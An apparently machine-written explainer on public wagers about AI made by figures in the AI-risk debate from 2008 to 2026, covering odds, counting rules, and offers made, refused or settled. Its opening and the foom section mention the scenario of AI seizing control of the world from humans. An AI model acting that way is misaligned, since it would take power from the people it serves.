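# Public bets on AI by leading figures in the AI risk debate, 2008 to 2026: how many were offered, accepted, settled and paid

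## Public bets and the dispute over AI risk

A public bet is a wager with published terms, a named counterparty and a stake. People who argue about the dangers of AI have been proposing such bets to one another for nearly two decades, mostly on blogs and on X, and often after a long exchange that changed neither side's mind. Some of them think AI could take control of the world from humans within a few years, while others expect its effects to be closer to those of electricity.

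In August 2026, for example, Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics who doubts that AI will cause explosive economic growth, offered a bet in a post on X. Within about two days he had agreed terms with William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives much of its attention to AI risk. Moll's side staked $240,000 and MacAskill's $60,000, most of it from three other people. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written agreement, names the government data series that will settle the bet. It measures growth against the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession cannot count, and it limits the population figure to human beings in case official statistics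 ever include AI systems. Nobody holds the money in the meantime, and payment is "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

### Betting as a test of sincerity

A large part of the purpose of betting is to get precise terms like these. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, calls the usual way of describing a disagreement "vague poetry". *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the numerical terms the two men agreed on instead. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspected that AI would change the world economy enormously but could not say whether for better or worse. He wins if, in any year to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output has plausibly reached four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it. Karnofsky could also check these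 numbers against history, and he believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

A bet also has an end date and a loser, which most forecasts in essays and interviews lack. Caplan set out the etiquette of betting in a mock-solemn vow, *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, 2012). Anyone who takes the oath agrees that, when challenged to bet on a statement, they will bet on it, refine it or retract it. Losers agree to pay promptly and not claim they were "really right", because they should have stated any reservations before betting.

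LessWrong's *Betting*, a reference page on the forum that hosts much of the AI risk debate, argues that anyone offered a bet that looks profitable on their stated beliefs should either accept it or change those beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. A person who does neither probably holds the belief less firmly than they claim. Caplan goes further and treats betting as a duty of intellectuals.

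Refusing a bet is weaker evidence than this suggests. People can turn down a good bet because they dislike risk or doubt that the other side will pay. They may also worry about who accepts. One reader of Caplan's oath pointed out that an open offer tends to attract people who know more about the subject than the person making it. Caplan's defenders answer the point about risk by saying that even a very cautious person should accept at some odds, and that many people who cite caution own shares. The argument has gone on for years with little counting of bets. When someone asked on Twitter in July 2013 why people who favor betting don't bet more, Caplan replied that getting "wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (preserved on Econlib, 2013).

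### Odds and break-even probability

The odds of a bet carry some information about what the two sides believe, though less than readers tend to assume. In an invented example, Ana thinks that by the end of 2030 a robot will run a restaurant kitchen without human help, and Ben thinks it won't. Ana puts up $100 and Ben $400, so Ana stakes 1 to win 4. If her chance of winning is p, she gains p × $400 and loses (1 − p) × $100 on average. These are equal when 500p = 100, so p = 20%. This is the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bet neither gains nor loses money on average. For anyone who stakes s to win w, it is s / (s + w).

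If Ana believes the chance is 30%, she expects to come out $50 ahead. Ben expects to profit as long as he puts the robot's chance below 20%. So if both are betting to make money, an outsider learns only that Ana's estimate is above 20% and Ben's is below it. The growth bet between MacAskill and Moll has the same 4:1 odds, and so the same 20% threshold. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, a threshold of one in six. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, asked whether that was really Karnofsky's threshold or whether something else had influenced the stakes.

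Accepting a bet at long odds can reveal little about how likely someone thinks they are to win. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long been skeptical of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years there. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000 that AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, which makes sense only if he is at least about 91% sure. Marcus breaks even if AI has a 9% chance of falling short, so he could sensibly accept whether he thought that unlikely or almost certain. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have pledged to donate their own sum to charity whoever wins, so the loser gives up the choice of charity but no extra money.

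Hedging can also weaken the link between odds and belief. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a bettor who had arranged his wagers so that he could not lose, which meant his bets did not reveal his views. Tabarrok thinks this is rare, since many bets have no counterpart elsewhere to offset them. Most AI bets have no such counterpart, although someone who expects a boom can also buy shares in chipmakers.

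A dollar also may not be worth the same in both outcomes. Suppose Ana would win only in a world so rich that an extra dollar mattered half as much to her. She would then need a one-in-three chance of winning to break even, instead of one in five. In the extreme case of human extinction, winnings are worth nothing because the winner is dead. This is why people make prepaid bets on extinction, in which the skeptic pays at the start and gets back more if the world survives.

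### What the bets are about

The most serious dispute is whether AI could kill humanity or take power from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose ideas led to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned of this danger for longer than almost anyone. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky comparing the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process line might lead to an extinction-level threat.

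Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, sounds calmer and gives numbers. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. He is estimating what AI could do, not how likely it is to do it. Greg Colbourn, who founded a hostel in Blackpool for people working on effective altruist projects, thinks catastrophe is likely enough to campaign for a halt to AI development.

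In this debate, "skeptic" usually means someone who doubts how powerful AI will become or how soon. Caplan, for example, is skeptical of superintelligence itself. A few skeptics are still quite worried. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) writes, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He thinks people are too scattered and varied for machines to wipe out, but that unreliable AI could still help to start wars or wreck infrastructure, and he wants a pause.

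Many of the bets are about dates. A person's "timelines" are their estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked on LessWrong as early as November 2020 how one might bet on short timelines. He later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote it. Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Marcus, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, lists breakthroughs still needed for AGI and expects them to take at least a decade.

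AGI is awkward to bet on because every bet has to define it afresh. Freddie deBoer, an essayist and AI skeptic, avoided the word when he challenged Alexander to a bet in February 2026. Kling quotes his reason in *AI and the Economy*: terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly", whereas unemployment and wages are more or less measurable.

Growth is also measurable, and the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated it in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Besiroglu was then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year, so this means about 20% a year, or about 90 years of ordinary growth in ten. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and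 Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, assuming that AI could do most or all of the work people do.

Besiroglu's case rests on the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Doubling the workers and machines should double output even if nobody invents anything. But more workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use, so output more than doubles. In the past this loop ran slowly because people reproduce slowly, but firms can manufacture AI workers as fast as they can build chips.

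Clancy answered with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which progress requires completing all of a large number of tasks. Speeding up half of them does little by itself because the other half takes as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers helps, but if machines take over 1% of tasks each year while invention gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth continues at its usual pace. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

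Besiroglu largely accepted that, but replied that computing power was growing so quickly that automation would probably take decades, while Clancy's argument requires about a century. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", from drug trials to building permits. Their main disagreement is over how long the last tasks will take to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine such counterarguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and reached only tentative judgments.

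None of these percentages applies directly to the bets. The 65% assumes that powerful AI already exists and refers to a decade of growth, while the MacAskill–Moll bet requires only one year of 15% growth, but by 2033 and with or without AGI. Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch researcher and perhaps the regular bettor most confident in fast growth, accepted a much higher threshold with a later deadline. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wins if, before 2043, world output or energy use in some year exceeds its previous peak by 30%.

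The remaining dispute is whether present methods have hard limits, and the Riemann proof has sharpened it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but wrote that it does not mean AGI has arrived. He argued that Alpöge steered the work and relied on Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else.

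Yudkowsky concluded from the same proof that the methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including building better AI. The two agree that checkability made the difference but disagree about how much of the world is checkable. The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet include both easily checked ones, such as turning written proofs into a form that a computer can verify, and harder ones to check, such as writing books of Pulitzer quality.

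### Why the count starts in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, a George Mason economist best known for his work on prediction markets, argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about how fast AI would take off. Yudkowsky defended a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. Haggstrom (2013) summarizes the result as a machine able to take over the world after perhaps weeks or even hours. Hanson thought AI was far more likely to rise gradually and in many places. They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013) collects the blog posts.

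Most of what people later bet on was already part of the 2008 debate in some form, above all the speed of the change and whether it ends in a takeover. The idea of betting on these questions was also present. Caplan recalled on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had talked him out of a childhood prejudice against gambling. From 2008 on, the debate had two well-known opponents with sharply different expectations, and at least one of them thought that people who disagree should bet.

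The count runs from 2008 to 6 December 2026, so it leaves out some older wagers on AI. A notable one dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, by 2029.

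## Rules for counting a bet

The 2008 starting date is the easiest rule to apply. The others take judgment, so two careful people could reach very different totals. Counting takes four steps: deciding whose bets matter, deciding what counts as a bet, searching for offers, and checking whether anyone accepted each offer, whether it has come due and whether the loser paid.

A review of climate bets offers a model for counting bets on AI. People have bet on global temperatures since at least 1989, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt reviewed the results in *Don’t climate bet against the house* (2021). He listed offers that nobody accepted and losers who never paid, as well as wins.

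### Whose bets, and which ones

Someone is a prominent figure if others in the debate regularly cite or argue with their published views on the dangers or pace of AI. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcus and Caplan clearly qualify. Other cases are less clear, so anyone repeating the count should write down their list of names before searching, to avoid adding people because they turned out to have made a bet. Once someone is on the list, their earlier bets count too. This matters for people like Kokotajlo, who was asking how to bet on short timelines more than four years before *AI 2027* made him widely known.

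Under the strict rule, a bet counts if it meets five conditions:

1. At least one side is a prominent figure.
2. The result decides where some money goes.
3. Anyone can read the terms.
4. Both sides have publicly identified themselves.
5. The question is about AI.

The loose rule requires only public terms on a question about AI. It also counts rival forecasts with nothing at stake, bets between lesser-known people, bets for a dinner, and trades on play-money markets, which are forecasting sites where people trade mainly in points. Every bet that meets the strict rule also meets the loose one, so adding the two totals would count those bets twice.

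Each rule has a weakness. The strict total leaves out cases where two well-known people publish precise, opposing probabilities, even if one of them turns out badly wrong. The loose total counts a trade worth a few points the same as a $100,000 bet.

The condition about AI also needs some interpretation. The MacAskill–Moll bet depends on US output per person, so MacAskill would also win if cheap fusion power caused the boom. It counts because both sides presented it as a bet on AI. A bet on unemployment between two people who disagreed about trade policy would not count.

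### Hard cases

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets up three separate wagers worth $300,000 in total. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Money changes hands only within each pair, so one loser could default while the others paid. The wagers count as three entries under the loose rule and one under the strict rule, because only MacAskill and Moll take part as public voices in the argument. The choice of rule affects the money more than the number of bets, since those two put up a sixth of the total.

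If MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 will go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. The bet still meets the money condition, because Moll would lose the money. The Marcus–Brundage bet also pays out to charity, and meets the condition because the result decides which charity benefits.

An open challenge counts as one offer, however many people could have accepted it, and each named person who accepts creates a separate bet. Barnett and Besiroglu made such an offer on LessWrong when they expected AI to take longer than many readers did. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered to bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. One of the events was an AI scoring above 80% on every part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

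Adding money to a bet does not create a new offer. In 2022 Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a bet about AGI. Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts then raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022). Musk did not reply. The terms stayed the same, so this counts as one offer, not accepted.

A reply that changes the odds counts as a new offer, not as an acceptance or a flat refusal. The atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, for example, was willing to bet on global cooling, but only at odds so long that, in Schmidt's view, they put him well inside the mainstream he was disputing.

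A bounty for finding errors is not a bet under either rule, because the person who reports an error risks only time and the person paying is buying a correction. *AI 2027* offered both bets and rewards for reporting mistakes, and only the offers to bet count.

Buying AI shares also fails both rules, because a share purchase has no named opponent, deadline or stated claim. There is a reasonable case for including it, since many people with strong views on AI have put far more money into shares than they would ever bet on X. But chipmakers' shares can rise sharply while their shareholders' predictions about AGI fail. Few people publish their holdings, and anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns part of some of these companies.

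Rival forecasts count only toward the loose total. For example, Christiano and Yudkowsky published different probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for school students, but staked nothing. Other people then traded points on the question on Manifold, which eventually marked its market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* "N/A", cancelling the trades without naming a winner. A market's outcome therefore has to be kept separate from which forecaster did better.

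### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil meets all five strict conditions. Kurzweil is one of the best-known forecasters of AI, and the terms have been public since April 2002. But the two men made the bet six years before the count begins, so it belongs in neither total. It is still a good comparison because its rules are unusually detailed and it remains open.

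Kapor and Kurzweil made their bet the first on Long Bets, a project of the nonprofit Long Now Foundation. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, on gwern.net, both sides pay in the same amount at the start, the project invests it, and everything goes to the winner's chosen charity. Giving the winnings to charity keeps the project within US gambling law, and collecting the stakes in advance prevents the loser from defaulting. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the stakes of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

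*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out a demanding test. In each trial, three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. That takes 24 hours of interviews, and a full session needs at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of two of the three people.

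Kapor and Kurzweil each sit on the committee that picks the judges, or send a representative, and together they choose a third member. If either man is unavailable by then, the foundation must appoint someone to represent his views, based on the essay he wrote in 2002. Few later AI bets have such careful provisions for a bettor's absence.

Only the foundation's own test can settle Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor. When people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). UC San Diego reports that AI models have since passed for human in conversations of five and 15 minutes, but the bet requires two hours. Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also depends only on the foundation's test. On Metaculus,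 another forecasting site, the estimate on a question written by Barnett (2020) at one point gave Kurzweil an 85% chance.

One offer connected to the bet does fall inside the period. Kevin Kelly, who helped start Long Bets, wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* in 2008 that Kapor was willing to double, triple or quadruple the stakes with Kurzweil or anyone else. This offer goes in the loose total because the only evidence for it is Kelly's report of what Kapor told him.

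### Finding and following the bets

The search uses words such as "bet", "wager", "odds" and "stake", and covers each person's blog and X account, LessWrong, Long Bets and the main forecasting sites. It also covers the opponent's pages, because often only one side mentions the bet again. Each entry needs the date of the last check and a saved copy of the posts, because people delete them.

The evidence for an offer is the original post. Someone's later memory of an offer is recorded only as a memory. An acceptance needs a public statement from each side agreeing to the same terms. The growth bet meets this rule because the written agreement links to five posts on X, from Moll's first proposal on August 14 to the final wording the next day. In 2007, the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong proposed a bet on global temperatures to Al Gore. Gore ignored the proposal, so it counts as one offer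 and no bet, even though Armstrong published updates for years on how the imaginary bet was going.

A bet comes due when its deadline passes, the deciding event happens or one side concedes. If one bettor claims victory and the other disputes it, the entry stays "due, result disputed" until the judge rules. Many bets have no judge, and the growth bettors have agreed only to choose a neutral one if they need to.

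Payment requires the strongest evidence. A bet counts as honored only if the loser has admitted losing and a public record shows that the money arrived. The best record is a statement from the winner, who has no reason to invent a payment, or a receipt from the charity. The loser's promise to pay isn't enough. If the side that was paid upfront in a prepaid bet loses, there must be evidence of both the upfront payment and the later payment to the winner.

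Each entry must record whether the loser paid as well as who won, because some losers of climate bets didn't pay. In 1989 Hugh Ellsaesser bet James Hansen $100 that there would be no record temperature within three years. The record came in 1990 and Ellsaesser paid in January 1991, so the bet counts as honored. James Annan clearly won $10,000 from two Russian scientists on the temperatures of 2012 to 2017, but they neither paid nor answered emails over the next two years. In a charity bet involving several people, some of the losers paid and many did not. The amount owed can also be uncertain. Zeke Hausfather thought Joe Bastardi owed him five steak dinners, but said it might be four. If neither side has mentioned payment, the entry reads "no record found", which does not count as a default.

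Schmidt concluded from the unpaid bets that if people accept bets with no money set aside and no intention of paying, betting no longer shows who means what they say. An accepted bet is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a paid one.

### Gaps in the record

Even the most careful search will not produce a fair sample of the bets people made. One reason for caution in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is that "we hear about some of the bets and we don't hear about others".

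Private bets are the most obvious omission from the count. The blogger Jeff Kaufman writes in *Long Term Bets* that he usually agrees a bet and confirms it by email, which is the easiest method but leaves no public record. Some private bets become known because the winner mentions them. Blockchain.News' *Sam Altman Claims Win on One‑Person Billion Dollar Company Bet* (2026), relaying a post on X, reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the New York Times he had won a bet with other technology executives on when the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear. This bet counts under neither rule because it has no published terms or named opponents. Long Bets' founders wanted to avoid this kind of gap, and Wired's 2002 report on the project's launch stressed that it would keep the terms of each wager public.

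Refusals are also easy to miss, which makes acceptance look more common than it is. Annan's $10,000 bet became a news story because two people accepted it and then lost. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* mentions that seven prominent climate contrarians had turned him down first. In AI, many refusals are probably buried in replies on X, where old threads are hard to search.

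The distortion may run the other way for payments. A winner who isn't paid has a reason to complain in public, but one who is paid may never mention it, so some of the bets marked "no record found" were probably paid. Record-keeping also affects the counts. Caplan publishes a list of his bets, so he will appear to have made more than someone who made just as many but kept no list.

Bettors also choose their terms. Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, most of them at even odds, when Gelman's blog discussed them. He had some luck, since he bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on January 31, 2020. But with an even chance on each bet, luck alone would produce 23 straight wins only about once in eight million tries. The post's explanation is that people bring Caplan strong, unrealistic opinions and he is good at picking which ones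 to bet against.

Picking bets one is likely to win is a skill, but it differs from calibration, which is how closely someone's stated probabilities match how often things happen. A bettor who accepts only wagers they have a 95% chance of winning will win 23 in a row about 31% of the time, however poor their judgment on the questions they passed up. The first commenter under the post noted that Caplan had apparently never said how many bets he had turned down.

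## Offers that were refused, ignored or left open

### Marcus's challenges to Elon Musk

Gary Marcus made the two largest offers in the record, both to Elon Musk, and there is no record that Musk replied to either. The first came in 2022, days after Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list five tests that Marcus compiled with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Musk would win if AI could pass any three of them:

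- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what drives them
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kind of questions
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Other people's pledges raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, which also hosts the one between Kapor and Kurzweil and would have required both sides to pay in advance. Marcus said it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*.

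Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his predictions were hunches. They also called the $500,000 "chump change" for him, which weakens this test of his beliefs, because someone who would hardly notice losing that much could accept without being confident or ignore the offer without having doubts.

There is no record of Marcus withdrawing the 2022 offer, so it is formally still open. His side now looks weaker, because computer-checked proofs, the subject of the fifth test, were central to the work on the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

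In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered him a $1 million bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise it to $10 million. This is a second offer because the claim and deadline were new. A few days later Marcus reported in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he had not heard from Musk. The Wall Street Journal had also asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. Marcus added that in Musk's place he would not take the bet either, because the claim was almost certain to be untrue.

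In October 2024 Marcus said that his million-dollar offer still stood, according to Mind Matters. The 2025 deadline then passed without a bet. Musk has kept making predictions. Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* quotes him as saying that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI".

Marcus eventually made a bet based on his proposals, but with Miles Brundage. They drew their ten tasks from examples in those proposals and avoided any that depended on unpredictable advances in hardware, which rules out the robot cook.

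### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

Freddie deBoer offered a much smaller bet with much more detailed terms. In mid-February 2026 he proposed to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI "will not meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years". The winner would collect on February 14, 2029. A reader copied the wording into the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

DeBoer defined a normal economy by 17 conditions, and he wins only if all of them hold. The LessWrong user zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, reproduced the full list. The main conditions are:

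| Measure | DeBoer wins only if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | it is 18% or lower |
| People aged 25 to 54 in the labor force | the share is 68% or higher |
| Jobs in each occupational category | no category loses 50% or more |
| GDP after inflation | it is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Labor productivity | it grows no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
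| S&P 500 share index | it is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| Jobs in professional and business services | they fall by no more than 35% |
| Median pay in computing and mathematical jobs, after inflation | it falls by no more than 60% |
| Income share of the top 1% | it is below 35% |

Most of these limits are very loose. Many people told deBoer that unemployment would never reach 18%. He replied in a comment to Kling that it had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that some other catastrophe would not break.

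But 17 loose limits can still add up to a risky bet, because deBoer would lose if any one of them were broken. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, the chance that all 17 held would be about 60%. At 95% each, it would be about 42%.

The conditions are not independent, which helps deBoer. A depression that broke the unemployment limit would probably break several others too, so his ways of losing overlap. Manifold traders priced each condition at about 90%, according to a comment on *Will the US economy still be normal*. If the conditions were independent, deBoer would have a 17% chance of winning, but Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* had him at 61%. Part of the gap may exist because the individual prices are too low, since traders have little reason to tie up points for three years to push a price from 90% to 99%. Kling also gave him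 about 60%.

The condition on occupational categories looks the easiest to break. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into a small number of broad groups and hundreds of narrow occupations, and deBoer did not specify which he meant. One Manifold trader noted that if he meant the narrow occupations, he could lose because of translators alone. A reader of deBoer's newsletter suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

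Conversely, deBoer could win in a terrible economy, since unemployment of 17% and a 29% fall in GDP would both be within his limits. His winning would therefore not show that AI had changed little, and he might lose only because AI had replaced translators.

Alexander turned down the three-year deadline but offered to make "the same bet for 2036". In his reply, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and said that large economic effects might take a few years more. Precariat Musings treats his reply as a conditional acceptance, but a changed deadline makes a new offer, so the exchange counts as two offers and no bet.

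DeBoer took the reply as a retreat. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarizes a February 18 interview in which he discussed it and accused AI enthusiasts of making extravagant claims, then falling back on longer timescales when pressed. TBPN Digest described the bet as unsettled, and there is no record of a later agreement.

The accusation fits Alexander poorly, since the economic forecasts that annoyed deBoer came largely from company executives. Alexander's own estimates, published four months later in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), also help explain his refusal. He gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 25% chance that it would then take less than three years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then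 much of the disruption could come after February 2029.

His counteroffer would need new limits, because deBoer could lose a ten-year version of the bet in an ordinary boom. GDP would pass deBoer's 35% ceiling by 2036 if it grew by just over 3% a year. The S&P 500 would pass its ceiling if it gained about 12.5% a year, which would be a good decade for shares but not a revolutionary one.

### The *AI 2027* invitation

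When Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it invited anyone who disagreed to bet against the scenario. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It tells people who dispute a forecast "we'd love to find a bet", leaving the stakes and odds to negotiation.

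The team had confirmed two bets within a few weeks. AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, gives the terms. Alexander lists it among the posts he wrote or co-wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA*.

Diego Basch bet that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The milestone is roughly an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. Each side staked $100, and Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge.

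Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. He loses $800 if *AI 2027* is at least as accurate as of April 2028 and wins $100 if it isn't, so he needs about an 89% chance of winning to break even. The follow-up post includes a complaint that the team is "basically giving money away to Jan". The judges will come from a list of three people, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the three best AI models available at the time.

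Many other people had proposed bets, and the team was still working through them. Most were about whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI improving AI, would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team did not want to make that bet repeatedly, so it asked for bets on other questions, such as what would follow if an explosion did happen. This is a sensible way to learn more from each bet. Even so, the team had a total of $200 at risk on its two confirmed bets, when almost a million people had visited the scenario's website.

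It is unclear when the team stopped accepting bets. In February 2026 a reader of deBoer's newsletter mentioned having bet with the team "back when they were accepting them", which suggests that the invitation had closed by then. However, a surviving copy of the project's page still carries the invitation, with no notice of closure. The reader had bet that US GDP would not grow by an average of more than 20% a year over any five-year period. For the team to win, GDP would have to reach about two and a half times its starting level in five years. The team has not publicly confirmed the bet, so it is not counted here as accepted. Judging by their titles, none of the AI Futures Project's other 2025 posts is a later report on bets.

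### Kokotajlo's earlier offers

Kokotajlo had been looking for people to bet with long before *AI 2027*. The replies to his LessWrong question of November 2020 disappointed him, so he proposed three deals to people who expected AGI later than he did:

- He would pay someone immediately. If they later came round to his view, they would say so publicly and give him a platform.
- He would pay someone to spend two hours discussing timelines with him on the record, and he could call for a second conversation whenever he liked.
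- Someone would give a share of their working hours to his projects for five years, and he would give the same share of his own hours to theirs for the rest of his life.

These are all ways of buying influence before AGI arrives, when Kokotajlo thought it would matter most. He saw that paying for a later admission has a weakness, because the other person decides whether he was right and has a reason to decide that he wasn't. He also thought the exchange of working hours probably asked too much. One AI safety researcher's comments encouraged him to pursue the other two, but there is no record that anyone accepted. None of the deals meets the strict rule, because where the money goes never depends on the outcome.

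Kokotajlo did agree on a test with Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author on explosive growth. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need for his experiments. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. If it happened within four, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's. Erdil confirmed these terms in public. They staked only their opinions, so the agreement counts under the loose rule alone.

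### Grilo's approaches

Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, tried to get Kokotajlo to bet money on his energy forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for humanity using 1,000 times as much energy was 2031, while Erdil's was 2177. Grilo assumed a constant growth rate from 2023 to 2031, which would mean about 32 times as much energy by 2027, and offered to bet €10,000 at even odds that the increase would be smaller.

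Kokotajlo declined because he did not expect steady growth. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and an economy of self-replicating robots within about three more years. His forecast for 2027 was the same as Grilo's, so they had nothing to bet on in the next few years, even though their long-run forecasts differed by more than a century.

In January 2025 Grilo offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that superintelligence, as defined in a Metaculus question, would not arrive by the end of 2028. That was slightly later than Kokotajlo's median date, so the bet favored Kokotajlo by his own forecast. Kokotajlo replied that money was worth much more to him before AGI than after it. The two discussed a prepaid version, but Kokotajlo said an ordinary loan would serve him better, and Grilo eventually agreed.

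Kokotajlo added that he had already made several small prepaid bets, worth about $1,000 in total, to prove he was serious. He did not want to give up money for that again, but said he was open to any bet he could expect to profit from. His refusal is therefore poor evidence that he doubted his forecast.

Grilo publicly offered the same superintelligence bet to anyone with short timelines. He also wrote that he had been messaging "some prominent people who are worried about AI" about similar bets, with "no success so far". His explanation was that people probably did not really believe in short timelines. He did not name the people he had messaged, say how many there were, or make clear whether they had refused or not answered. These approaches don't count as offers because they were private.

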